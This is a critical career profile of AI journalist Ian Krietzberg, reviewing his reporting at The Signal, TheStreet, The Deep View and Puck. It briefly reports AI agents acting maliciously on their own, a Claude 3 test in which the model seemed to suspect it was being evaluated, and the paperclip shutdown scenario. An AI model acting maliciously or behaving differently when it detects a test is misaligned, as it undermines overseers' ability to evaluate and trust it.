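# Ian Krietzberg's career in journalism, from TheStreet to The Deep View and Puck

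## Student newspaper, early bylines and TheStreet, to April 2024

Ian Krietzberg is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI). He reported on technology for TheStreet, a US financial news website, from April 2023 to April 2024, then edited The Deep View, a free daily email newsletter about AI, until May 2025. In June 2025 he joined Puck, a US subscription news company, as its first AI correspondent. He still held that post in March 2026, when Roush (2026) wrote about him in *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism*.

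### The College of New Jersey and The Signal

Krietzberg studied journalism and professional writing at the College of New Jersey, and most of the early work on his portfolio site comes from its student newspaper, The Signal. He started writing for the paper a few days into his first semester, according to its spring 2021 staff list, *Editorial Board and Production Office*.

Krietzberg's first stories, from September 2019, were beginner's assignments for *The Signal*. He covered the Student Finance Board, which funds campus groups, and reported on a request from the campus chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery for $500 for a retreat at an escape room in Princeton. By November he had a better story on the same beat, as the board had suspended its own activities pending a review of its finances and conduct. He also wrote about world news, including the attack on Saudi oil facilities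 and the first Trump impeachment inquiry, relying on The Guardian and The New York Times for the facts.

He became Nation & World editor and then Arts & Entertainment editor. He used the second title in 2020 on two articles that followed the murder of George Floyd, both written with the reviews editor, Esther Morales. Much of his work from these years is about music and film. He interviewed the actor Jeremy Piven and the singers John Ondrasik and David Cook, and reviewed albums by Bruce Springsteen and AJR. His author page at The Signal also includes a review of the James Bond film *No Time To Die*.

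In spring 2021 he was one of two managing editors, in charge of the arts, features and opinions sections. That February, in *An interview with President Foster*, Krietzberg (2021) examined why the college was reopening its campus during the Covid-19 pandemic. He began by noting that the United States had close to 5 million recorded cases and about 160,000 deaths in August 2020, when the college decided to teach the fall semester remotely. By February 3, 2021, with a partly in-person semester under way, the country had more than 26 million cases and 448,759 deaths.

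Kathryn Foster, the college's president, answered that the college was now prepared, and that keeping students away also harmed them, including their mental health. Sharon Blanton, the vice president for operations, said that the college could not buy enough wipes, sanitizer and face coverings in August, but now had a stockpile for the whole semester. Foster's remaining worry was whether people would follow the rules. The opening comparison is sharp, but only administrators respond to it. Krietzberg interviewed four officials and quoted two of them, but included no student, professor or doctor who could test their claims. He interviewed Foster and Blanton again on the same subject in January 2022.

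None of the 20 Signal pieces at the top of his portfolio mentions AI. The closest he came to writing about technology was a November 2021 opinion piece, *Social Media is Killing Us*, which argued that social media rewards public punishment and crowds out conversation (Krietzberg, 2021). His main examples were the online reactions to the comedian Dave Chappelle's jokes about transgender people and to the writer J.K. Rowling. He wrote that disagreement on a moral question does not make either side evil, and he ended by proposing social media as "our first collective sacrifice" if people wanted to understand one another again. The piece is a polemic that quotes only Chappelle and cites no research on how the platforms affect their users.

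He signed that piece as managing editor, so he became editor-in-chief later and held the post only briefly, probably for the spring semester of 2022. In the biography he posted while at The Deep View, Krietzberg said he left the paper in May 2022. In his farewell letter, he mentions "nearly three years" there and his coming graduation. Roush (2025), in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence*, calls him a graduate of the college without giving a year. The staff list has him as a sophomore in spring 2021, so he seems to have graduated in three years, in or around May 2022.

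### Early outlets

By his own account Krietzberg began writing professionally in high school. The menu of his portfolio site, where Krietzberg sorts his work by publication, has entries for these outlets besides the ones already named:

- CNBC, the business news channel
- Patch, a network of local news sites
- Screen Rant and The Young Folks, which cover film, television and other entertainment
- Two Story Melody and The Song Wire, two music sites

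Four of them (CNBC, Patch, The Young Folks and Screen Rant) also appear in a trade notice by Roush (2024), *Tech reporter Krietzberg departs TheStreet for new opportunity*. Neither man gives dates or job titles, and both use the phrase "previously written for", which could equally describe a staff job, an internship or freelance work. The order of these jobs is therefore unknown, as is how Krietzberg made a living between leaving The Signal in May 2022 and starting at TheStreet eleven months later. The entertainment and music sites match what he was writing for the student paper.

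The portfolio also has a page for The Wall Street Journal, with two items dated November 13, 2019 and May 6, 2020, when Krietzberg was in his first year of college. Both appeared in Future View, an opinion feature for which the Journal invited students to answer a set question in fewer than 250 words and published the best responses. The first item was about whether trans women should compete in women's sports, and the second was about whether colleges should reopen in fall 2020. These student opinion pieces are not evidence that he reported for the paper.

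### TheStreet

TheStreet is the first employer where Krietzberg's role is clear. In 2024 Roush described Krietzberg as a tech reporter there, and in 2025 as a staff writer. Jim Cramer, the host of CNBC's stock-picking program *Mad Money*, founded the site, which Dorfman (2022) called "a popular financial website" in *Catching falling knives*. Its readers are investors, and Krietzberg's articles include stock symbols after the names of listed companies even when the subject is climate change.

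Krietzberg joined TheStreet in April 2023, five months into the AI boom. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request, on November 30, 2022, and by March Hollander (2023) wrote in *The New World of ChatGPT* that it had taken the technology world by storm. It became a business story almost immediately. In January, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune, in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that Microsoft had put billions of dollars behind OpenAI and that executives at other companies were worried about it. AI was now daily news for TheStreet, which follows share prices, because a new model or partnership could change what investors thought of Microsoft, Google or the chipmaker Nvidia.

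Roush's two accounts of what Krietzberg covered at TheStreet differ. In 2025, Roush wrote that he covered "tech and trending news." In April 2024, as Krietzberg was leaving, Roush wrote that he had covered AI companies, safety, regulation and ethics "extensively", with Elon Musk's companies, mainly Tesla and SpaceX, as an offshoot. The descriptions would both fit if Krietzberg began as a general technology reporter and narrowed his beat to AI over the year. The articles from his last weeks also suggest this, though Roush does not say when the change happened.

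The possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, usually called existential risk, became front-page news about a month after he started. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, in The New York Times, that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

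The statement asked for nothing specific, unlike an open letter that March, which had called for a pause in AI research. Some experts objected to the statement the day it came out, and Fortune (2023) reported their view that talk of future existential risks was counter-productive. Their complaint was about where attention goes, and a person can make it without having an opinion on whether AI could kill everyone. This is one reason the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments that year.

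Krietzberg covered the statement for TheStreet. In another 2023 article he sorted the wider argument into three groups: the "doomers", their critics, and people who weigh the technology's costs against its benefits. Including the third group is useful because reports that only set alarm against dismissal leave it out. The groups overlap, however. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, is among the best-known people warning about the technology, which puts him in the first group. Yet he had refused to sign the March letter because, Fortune reported, he thought researchers in China would continue even if those in America stopped, and that reasoning fits the third group.

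The argument was still unresolved three years later. Hinton has since put the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, though he calls all such figures guesses, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own and cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

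Krietzberg's portfolio has a page of 20 articles from the end of his year at TheStreet. They are undated, but they cover events from March 2024, including the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Reddit's first day on the stock exchange, and the Justice Department's antitrust suit against Apple. Fifteen of the articles are about AI, three are about space, and the other two are the Apple and Reddit stories. He chose which articles to display, so the selection may overstate AI's share of his work, but it agrees with Roush's description of his beat.

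These pieces often address hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. When Gladstone AI published a government-commissioned report of nearly 300 pages on "catastrophic" risks from AI, Krietzberg asked David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, about it. Bader saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also a lot of real threats, and the headline summarized his view as a lot of hype, but a good plan. His position matches that of the third group in the 2023 article.

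Krietzberg was blunter with Musk in an article headlined "No, Elon Musk, AI self-awareness is not 'inevitable'". It followed a story that Alex Albert, an engineer at Anthropic, shared on March 4, 2024 about the company's testing of Claude 3. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, engineers hide one sentence in a mass of unrelated documents and check whether the model can recall it. Here the hidden sentence was about pizza toppings. Albert wrote that Claude "seemed to suspect that we were running an eval on it" (a test of the model). Recognizing a test does not show self-awareness, however. A sentence about pizza stands out among unrelated documents, and a model trained on huge amounts of text could label it a likely test without being aware of anything.

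The largest group of articles deals with harm that AI was already causing, especially through deepfakes, which are computer-generated audio, pictures or video that convincingly imitate a real person. Krietzberg wrote a guide to them. He also profiled Breeze Liu, who founded a company to help victims of sexual deepfakes after the police did nothing about her own case. With more than two billion people due to vote in 2024, he looked at digital watermarks, which let others trace where material came from, and reported the finding that watermarks alone would not be enough.

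Krietzberg's article on Etsy, the online marketplace, had the clearest result. Simple searches of the site turned up dozens of explicit AI-generated images for sale, apparently in violation of its ban on pornography. After TheStreet published the story, Etsy removed several of the images and at least one entire shop. Most of the other 19 pieces start from an announcement, a report or an interview, but for this one Krietzberg checked a company's conduct against its own rules.

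He took the same practical approach to regulation. When the White House budget office told federal agencies to put "concrete safeguards" around their use of AI before the end of the year, he quoted an expert who said the memo was "where the rubber meets the road" and therefore more important than the executive order behind it.

Krietzberg also covered the money in AI, which was what TheStreet's readers had come for. In one article, Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater expected AI stocks to rise for another three to five years before ending in a bubble, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the bubble could burst within a year. Krietzberg also cited an estimate from the venture capital firm Sequoia that the industry had spent $50 billion on Nvidia's chips in the previous year and earned $3 billion in revenue. In another article, the venture capitalist Ari Newman called the question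 of how AI companies would make money "terrifying". Other stories covered big companies drawing in small ones, as when Microsoft hired away Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the startup Inflection, to run its new consumer AI division.

The late work relies too heavily on people with something to sell. Nearly half of the 20 articles center on a founder, an executive or an investor talking about their own field. In *Here's what AI for sustainability actually looks like*, IBM executives discuss AI and sustainability, though Krietzberg opens by saying that ChatGPT will not save the planet and points out how much energy AI consumes. The head of the photo-editing company Photoroom explains how it differs from OpenAI, and the inventor of an AI program for dyslexia explains how it helps families. The space stories follow the same pattern, except for one on orbital debris. For that article, Krietzberg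 went to Sean O'Keefe, a former head of NASA, who compared the space around Earth to the "Wild West" as SpaceX and Amazon prepared to launch tens of thousands more satellites.

On April 29, 2024, Roush reported that Krietzberg was leaving TheStreet for an unnamed "new opportunity", which turned out to be the editorship of The Deep View.

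## Editing The Deep View, 2024 to May 2025

The Deep View is a free newsletter that takes about five minutes to read. Its publisher, also called The Deep View, describes itself as "an independent media company". Advertisers buy space between the news items.

Krietzberg became editor-in-chief of The Deep View soon after leaving TheStreet at the end of April 2024. He gives no start date, but he signed the issue *OpenAI unveils GPT-4o, its 'best model ever'* (2024) as editor-in-chief, and the social media posts embedded in it place it around May 14. It may not have been his first issue. In The Deep View's archive, his name is on the May 5, 2025 issue, about Meta and copyright, but the six issues from May 12 to May 17 carry only the publication's name. He says on his portfolio site that he was editor-in-chief until May 2025, so he held the post for about a year.

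### The newsletter

At the time, Krietzberg described his job as "creating and implementing editorial strategy", which understates how much of the newsletter he wrote. Between July 19 and August 5, 2024, The Deep View published 12 issues, one every weekday, and he signed all of them. Many of his headlines from the year begin with "Report", "Study" or "Poll", because a writer with an issue due the next morning usually has to work from someone else's findings.

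Within that limit, Krietzberg covered a wide range of subjects for The Deep View. In July 2024 he wrote about Google's rising emissions and clinicians' fears about critical thinking, and published "The math behind the AI bubble". Later that month he called the results of a basic income study backed by Sam Altman "Another dose of AI hype", but six days later he credited Google DeepMind with a "major math breakthrough". In October, when Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, Krietzberg wrote about the "mainstreaming" of existential risk. A February 2025 issue covered autonomous warfare, and in March he reported from IBM's research center in Albany.

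By contrast, most weekend issues have only the newsletter's name on them, and many of their titles read like advertisements. Examples include "Build multi-agent GenAI applications within minutes with Dynamiq", from a Saturday in December 2024, and "Break language barriers and thrive in global markets", from a Sunday the following March. The archive's list does not label either as sponsored, though the emails themselves may have. As editor-in-chief, Krietzberg could still have contributed to these unsigned issues. He did sign one Saturday issue, on October 5, 2024, about Eric Xing, a university president he had just interviewed for the podcast.

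Advertising was easier to recognize in the weekday issues, at least the early ones. In May 2024, the email service Superhuman and Bright Data, which sells tools for collecting data from websites, each had a block of promotional text under the words "Together with". An asterisk marked the shorter sponsored links.

The December 13, 2024 issue is a good example of his weekday editions. It opens with a signed greeting, in this case a joke about Elon Musk's fortune, and a list of contents. The first story, part of a regular feature called "AI for Good", is about a climate model built by researchers at Stanford and Colorado State. The issue then has a story on the chatbot company Character.AI, links to other outlets' reporting, and a story on a new Harvard collection of public-domain books for training AI. The longest story is last and gives the email its title. The issue ends with a game, in which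 readers guess which of two pictures is real, and a poll.

In a newsletter this skeptical, "AI for Good" gave Krietzberg a regular place to describe worthwhile uses of AI, usually small models each built for one scientific task. In April 2025, for example, he used it to describe a system from the University of California, San Francisco that predicts Alzheimer's disease up to seven years before symptoms appear.

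He also did some original reporting for the digest. After Character.AI announced new protections following two lawsuits over harm to young users, he tested the app by posing as a 16-year-old. The characters were quicker than before to say they were artificial, but his sensitive messages still triggered no intervention. He had done a similar check on Etsy for TheStreet.

His choice of experts was less balanced. His own comments on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that could respond to speech and images, were fair. He called the speech "very fast and very smooth" and warned that demonstrations often disappoint once ordinary people use the product. But the two outside experts he quoted on the model's abilities, the software engineer Grady Booch and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, were both skeptics. Marcus took the absence of a GPT-5 as evidence of "diminishing returns", but one unreleased product is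 weak evidence for that.

### Two issues in detail

The main story on December 13 was about air pollution from the data centers that run AI. In *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), researchers at UC Riverside and Caltech, had counted pollution across AI's whole life cycle, including chip manufacturing, fossil-fuel power plants and data centers' backup diesel generators. They used a modeling tool from the Environmental Protection Agency to estimate its effects on people's health.

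In *The public health crisis of AI*, Krietzberg reported that researchers put the health cost of US data centers at about $5.6 billion in 2023. They projected that the cost could exceed $20 billion in 2030, with roughly 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Training one model about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 could pollute the air as much as driving from Los Angeles to New York and back more than 10,000 times, depending on how clean the local grid is. The researchers wanted companies to report this pollution in a standard way and to compensate the communities that breathe it.

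Krietzberg added a useful distinction between large language models, the big systems behind chatbots, and the small programs that scientists train on a few thousand photographs of tumors or ocean plastic. The complaint about energy applies mainly to the large models. He also added a useful local example from Memphis, Tennessee, where Musk's company xAI had installed at least 18 gas turbines to power its computers. The Southern Environmental Law Center said that the turbines had no permit and emitted formaldehyde in a city that already had poor air quality.

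The headline is stronger than the numbers support. The national figures are for all data centers, which also handle email, video and online shopping, and Krietzberg never separates AI's share. He also cites a finding that pollution from coal plants caused about 460,000 US deaths between 1999 and 2020. That is about 21,000 a year, or 16 times the projection for data centers in 2030, a comparison readers needed to judge the word "crisis". The story's only company statement is Google's, about AI helping with climate change, so no one in it responds to the study's health findings. Krietzberg returned to the subject a few months later, when he interviewed Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the study, on The Deep View's podcast.

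The April 21, 2025 issue is closer to an essay. In *A description, prediction and prescription*, Krietzberg presented the argument of "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, which is likely to take decades. They count electricity as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. A better method can arrive suddenly, but the economy changes only after somebody has built applications with it and others have put them to use. Insurers and courts still predict risk with decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are harder to check before use.

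Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a famous thought experiment about existential risk, in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity. They argue that engineers would test such a machine before giving it that much power, and would shut it down and redesign it if it misbehaved. In their view, the remaining risks come from people using AI for their own ends, including discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press.

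Krietzberg added examples of slow adoption, such as the failure of the Humane AI pin, a wearable gadget, and the payments company Klarna's retreat from replacing customer service staff with chatbots. He also addressed a statistic that suggested fast adoption. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. He pointed out that Apple's first computer cost the equivalent of about $3,700 today, while ChatGPT is free. The price difference explains why generative AI spread faster, but doesn't change the fact that it did.

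Krietzberg called the essay's framing "much-needed" and quoted nobody who disagreed with it. The obvious objection to its answer about paperclips is that testing protects people only if a dangerous system misbehaves during the test, and those who worry about existential risk doubt that a very capable one would. They also doubt that competing companies would always stop to redesign their systems. Krietzberg noticed that the argument holds only "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", and he judged that the evidence so far supported it.

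He then overstated his case, writing that almost every well-founded concern about AI has "almost nothing to do with the technology itself" and is about the people who might misuse it. That is hard to reconcile with his December story, in which the size of the models was the underlying cause of the harm. His remarks on software have also dated. He wrote that models which did well on coding benchmarks still failed at software engineering, but by June 2026 a Google engineer had appeared on the newsletter's own podcast to discuss AI's part in managing codebases of a million lines.

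Still, the essay Krietzberg had chosen was an important one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called it the most influential thing either of them had ever done and said they were expanding it into a book for publication in 2027.

Two days later, Krietzberg was plainer about his own priorities in *When the glitter of an economic boom clashes with the environment*. He examined an International Monetary Fund report which found that AI could use 1,500 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, about as much as India uses now. The IMF estimated the social cost of the extra carbon emissions at $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion, under 2% of what it expected AI to add to the economy. Krietzberg reasonably objected that the report was vague about where the economic gains would come from. He was weaker on the costs, writing that he was not sure how the IMF had calculated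 them and guessing that they were mostly health costs from air pollution. But the higher figure, divided by the 1.7 billion tons of emissions in the report, comes to $39 a ton, which suggests the IMF used the usual method in economics of pricing each ton to cover the future damage from climate change. He ended by saying that the one existential threat he was worried about "has little to do with AI."

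At TheStreet, Krietzberg had divided the debate over existential risk into camps. By April 2025, he was openly arguing for the camp that criticized the doomers.

### The podcast

Krietzberg also hosted an interview podcast, The Deep View: Conversations. The first guest, on September 18, 2024, was Marcus, who had a new book on taming Silicon Valley. Google Cloud sponsored the first two episodes. The Deep View promised listeners he would break down AI by "cutting through the hype to make clear what's important". Episodes were irregular at first, but by April 2025 a new one came out every Tuesday.

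Most of the interviews ran for 40 to 80 minutes, which gave him more time with a subject than the newsletter did. In January 2025 he spoke to Vijay Balasubramaniyan, the chief executive of the security company Pindrop, about how software can tell a cloned voice from a real one and how people can protect themselves. In February he spoke to Dor Skuler, the founder of Intuition Robotics, about how the company's companion robot, ElliQ, works, what happens to its users' data, and whether artificial companionship is ethical.

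Both men were there to talk about something they sell, and later guests usually did the same. The early guests included several independent academics, among them Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies the limits of self-driving cars. Of the 12 episodes from Skuler's onward that The Deep View describes in Krietzberg's voice, ten feature founders, executives or researchers from companies that build or use AI. The other two are with Ren and with Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management. Krietzberg's late work at TheStreet had also relied on industry sources.

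The podcast's website credits him with 27 episodes, which may be too many. The episode descriptions stop using the first person after episode 20. At one episode a week, the 27th would have come out after he left, although he could have recorded some in advance. His portfolio from this period also lists "The Deep View: Documentaries", but the documentaries' titles and dates are unknown.

### Readership and successors

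The size of Krietzberg's readership at The Deep View is uncertain because the only figures come from the company, mostly in appeals to advertisers. In May 2024 it claimed more than 200,000 readers and said it was adding thousands a week. It still claimed 200,000 that December, so either growth had slowed or the company had not updated the figure. By April 2025 it claimed 450,000. The Deep View (2025) claimed more than 600,000 newsletter subscribers in December 2025, and some of the archive's web pages now show 650,000, but both totals date from after his departure and do not measure his own readership.

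That announcement introduced Jason Hiner as the new editor-in-chief. Roush (2025), *Hiner departs ZDNet to become editor in chief of The Deep View*, also reports his move from the technology site ZDNet. The Deep View's newsletter and podcast were still running in June 2026, with Hiner, Sabrina Ortiz and Nat Rubio-Licht conducting the podcast's interviews.

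## AI correspondent at Puck, from June 2025

Puck sells subscriptions to email newsletters by named writers. It says it covers "America's power corridors", meaning Wall Street, Washington, Silicon Valley and Hollywood, and it also has newsletters on fashion, art and sports. Before Puck hired Krietzberg, its AI coverage came from writers who mainly covered other subjects. In March 2024, for example, Baratunde Thurston's *Hollywood's A.I. Judgment Day* described a Los Angeles screening of a *Terminator 2* parody that 50 artists had made almost entirely with AI. Thurston's previous piece was about President Biden's struggles with Black voters.

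On June 3, 2025, Puck welcomed Krietzberg as "our partner and A.I. correspondent". The word "partner" reflects the company's structure, which Puck advertises as "a new economic model in which writers are also partners in the business". Puck also tells subscribers that their money directly supports authors. The announcement gave no terms, so it is unclear whether Krietzberg received shares, part of the subscription revenue or something else.

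The arrangement changed who he was writing for. The Deep View was free, and its income depended on showing advertisers a large audience. Puck also sells advertising, but its readers pay, and a writer with a stake in the company has a reason to care whether they renew. Kevin Leary, who spent 22 months as the engineer of the company's website, says it has more than 50,000 subscribers in *Puck*, an undated page about that work. That figure is for the whole company, and the number who read Krietzberg is unknown.

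### The first weeks

Krietzberg first appeared on Puck's daily podcast, The Powers That Be, before his newsletter launched. In the June 27 episode, Puck's *A.I. Panic Disorder* (2025), he and guest host Julia Alexander discussed what people get right and wrong when they panic about AI. They then discussed a lawsuit against Anthropic in which a judge had found that training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception that allows the use of protected work without permission.

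Roush reported the hire in the trade press on July 6, more than a month after Puck announced it, and mistakenly called Krietzberg's former newsletter "The Daily View" instead of The Deep View.

The Hidden Layer started that week, probably on Tuesday, July 8. The newsletter came out twice a week, and in the issue of Thursday, July 10, Krietzberg thanked readers for their feedback on the "inaugural issue". A hidden layer is the part of a neural network, the kind of software behind modern AI, that sits between the input and the output. On July 10 he described the newsletter as a private email "on the business of A.I.", but by July 15 its stated subject was the "opaque, high-stakes world of artificial intelligence".

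His work fit the broader description. The July 10 issue covered a Microsoft advance in computational biology and included an interview with Anastasis Germanidis, co-founder of the video company Runway, about "world models", which simulate how an environment behaves. Five days later, Krietzberg wrote about hospitals' use of generative AI and how nurses "got caught in the middle". Later in July, he examined Uber's plans for a fleet of robotaxis and asked why governments were pushing people to adopt AI as well as helping companies develop it. With two issues a week instead of five, he could do more of his own interviews.

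### Reporting in 2025

One of his first subjects was a failed attempt to stop US states from regulating AI. The ban, usually called the moratorium, first appeared in May 2025 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1 after weeks of negotiation, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

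In *The A.I. Moratorium War Is Just Beginning…*, published the following week, Krietzberg called the removal "a shocking twist", partly because so many senators had supported it. He quoted Adam Thierer, the think tank analyst who first proposed the ban and who saw the reversal as a "major turning point in U.S. technology policy". Thierer had floated the idea in a 2024 position paper, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. He modeled it on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, and wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Because the ban was his idea, Thierer is a good source on what its supporters might try next but a less reliable judge of how much its defeat mattered.

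On August 7, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Krietzberg (2025) published *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, in which he judged the model "more of an incremental update than a paradigm-shifting breakthrough". He based the article on an OpenAI press briefing and interviews with two academics.

He explained that GPT-5 combined a fast model for ordinary questions with a "reasoning" model for harder ones, and a router chose between them for each prompt. It scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, but was well behind Elon Musk's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning. It could take in 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, compared with a million for the older GPT-4.1. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 made things up less often than its predecessors. Krietzberg asked the company whether a new architecture was responsible, but it did not clarify.

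The two academics were unimpressed by GPT-5. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology called its coding gains "low-hanging fruit", because Anthropic's models were already better at coding than OpenAI's, and said that improvements across the industry were slowing down. John Licato, who runs a lab on machine and human reasoning at the University of South Florida, said the model should have been called GPT-4.2. But he also told Krietzberg that science normally advances by small changes, and that companies announce a major release once they have enough of them, so by his account GPT-5's incremental gains were not a sign of trouble.

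Krietzberg wrote that the model particularly impressed people who had tested it before release, but he quoted none of them, which leaves a gap in the article's sourcing. Bader warned that testing before a release rarely captures how a model performs and that finding its real limits takes millions of users, a warning that applies equally to a skeptical verdict given on launch day.

The doubts date from August 2025. By November 2026, later OpenAI models had scored far higher than GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, so the slowdown Bader described was a poor predictor of the next 15 months. Those later results do not affect Licato's narrower complaint that GPT-5 did not deserve its version number.

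After the article, Krietzberg spoke with Gary Marcus about the "GPT-5 fallout" and shared the conversation on August 12. Marcus had been the first guest on his podcast at The Deep View. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed* describes Marcus as a longtime skeptic of the idea that companies can make AI much better simply by making language models larger. Marcus called GPT-5 "the latest incremental advance" and thought it felt rushed.

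Krietzberg had good reason to consult Marcus that week, since many people had expected far more from GPT-5 than it delivered. However, some of the support Marcus cited was anecdotal. In *GPT-5 Overdue, Overhyped and Underwhelming*, he shared messages from disappointed readers, including an "NBA President" whose two favorite test problems the model had failed. He also quoted a journalist who told him that many people online had named the launch day "Gary Marcus Day". After Bader and Licato, Marcus was the third skeptic Krietzberg had consulted about GPT-5 in less than a week, much as he had done with GPT-4o the year before.

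That month he also interviewed Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at an Amazon laboratory that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They talked for 45 minutes. His article, *Amazon's A.G.I. Prime*, opens with her anxiety about the alerts and messages that appear whenever she turns on her computer, which was one reason she was interested in AI.

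For *Id, Ego & A.I.*, published in early September, Krietzberg tested Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI was marketing as the first built specifically for therapy. Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025) reported that investors including Andreessen Horowitz had put $93 million into the company. Slingshot had spent 18 months developing Ash, and 50,000 people had tried early versions. Neil Parikh, one of Slingshot's two founders, said he wanted to help with a shortage of mental health providers.

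Krietzberg interviewed a co-founder, downloaded the app right after the call, and then sent transcripts of his conversations with the chatbot to a psychiatrist at the University of California, Los Angeles. When he told Ash that one of his best friends had moved to Boston, it acknowledged the loss and asked whether they had tried to keep in touch by phone. He texted the friend the next day. He admitted that he had already planned to and that taking advice from a chatbot felt strange, but he found the reminder useful.

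This was better reporting than an interview with the founder alone. He had also tested Character.AI himself, but with Ash he brought in a clinician to read the results. Still, a friend's move to another city is a mild problem, and one reporter's conversations cannot settle the hard question of how a therapy chatbot treats someone in serious distress.

ClearHealthCosts (2026) reported in August 2026 that Slingshot had since released a clinical study of 300 participants, which it ran with academic researchers. Slingshot said that the study showed a positive effect on users' mental health, and that Ash would not lead people with serious problems astray. The study is much stronger evidence than a single reporter's trial, but Slingshot was testing a product it sells, and a group of 300 could easily be too small to reveal a rare and serious harm.

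In November Krietzberg returned to AI's energy use, a regular subject of his at The Deep View. *A.I. Goes Nuclear!* covered plans by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to run data centers on nuclear power. He cited nuclear safety experts who warned that weaker regulation could create risks. He also pointed out that the White House was loosening the rules, and said it was often "mirroring the language" of the companies that would benefit.

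The experts' warning is more serious because nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years to develop, according to the AI Now Institute's *New Work on AI Energy Infrastructure and Regulatory Safety*, and AI companies want the electricity much sooner. Regulators can shorten the wait only by speeding up or dropping some of the checks that protect the public. The institute, a critic of the industry, also objects that people are using an "AI arms race" to justify rolling back those checks. A supporter of nuclear power could answer that some of the checks cause delays without improving safety, and that many data centers would otherwise use natural gas, whose pollution Krietzberg had written about in 2024.

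Some of his articles were less wary. His September article on Aloe, a startup whose AI could apparently build, check and use its own software tools, had the headline "Dawn of the Self-Building A.I." A person he interviewed for it repeated the headline in a post saying that Aloe's system had "leapt ahead to state-of-the-art", and Krietzberg reposted it. Puck's editors may have written the headline, but it gave a young company the kind of slogan he usually criticizes. That month he also presented the opposite view in *School of Grok*, in which professors who had signed an open letter about AI in universities discussed whether the technology is compatible with the aims of higher education.

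### Appearances and publicity

Krietzberg became a regular guest on other people's programs. On July 9, 2025, he discussed AI in sports, including automated umpires, on Puck's sports podcast, The Varsity. In August, he and two colleagues, Alexander and the legal writer Eriq Gardner, debated whether audiences would accept AI-generated entertainment.

His best-documented appearance outside Puck was on Intelligent Machines, a weekly show from the technology podcast network TWiT. He was the guest on the July 30, 2025 episode, *I Pay A Gentleman on Etsy* (2025), and discussed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to TWiT's written summary of the conversation, *Inside the Trump Administration's AI Deregulation Strategy*, he found the plan closer to a Silicon Valley wish list than to balanced policy. TWiT produced the summary with AI and had a person edit it, so the comparison may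 not be in his words.

Krietzberg calls himself "a sought-after moderator, panelist, analyst, and speaker" at events and on broadcasts. He does not name the events in that description, so it is hard to judge how much of this work he does. He also notes that InsideHook, a lifestyle publication, put The Hidden Layer on its list of the best new newsletters in November 2025, four months after it launched.

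Puck describes Krietzberg as "a visionary reporter at the forefront of his field" who has the "candid insights of a practitioner". The first phrase is typical of Puck, which in the same set of descriptions calls Gardner "America's foremost expert on media and entertainment law" and the sports writer John Ourand "the industry's preeminent journalist". The word "practitioner" is misleading if it means someone who builds AI, because Krietzberg's career has been in journalism.

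Krietzberg describes the job more modestly and specifically. He wants to help readers understand a "complex and often frightening" subject, and says he finds the investment that keeps AI companies afloat as fascinating as the geopolitics and the science. Puck emphasizes deals, Wall Street and Washington, the coverage it sells to subscribers.

### How he says he works

In early 2026 Krietzberg described his method to Talking Points, a newsletter from the communications firm JSA+Partners, and Roush published an extract on March 4. Krietzberg said he tells real innovation from marketing by asking whether evidence supports the claim, and that "the conversation can start and stop there." He relies heavily on academics who have studied AI for decades, and thinks the basic questions, such as whether a machine can think, have not changed since the 1950s.

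His articles support the part about academics. For example, his main source on GPT-5 was Bader, whom he had also interviewed for TheStreet in 2024. In that interview, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg (2024) noted that the State Department had paid $250,000 for the report they were discussing. Returning to the same expert helps a reporter learn how that person thinks, but it also narrows the range of opinion, and academics are not necessarily neutral about hype.

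The evidence test works best on claims about a product that already exists. If a company announces that its model makes fewer mistakes, a reporter can ask for the results and an outside check. Nobody can have direct evidence of what next year's models will do, so a reporter judging a forecast has to compare arguments and past trends, and can easily slip from "no evidence yet" to "it won't happen". In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg was right to doubt that the new model was close to AGI, but the article gave readers little reason to expect the progress that followed.

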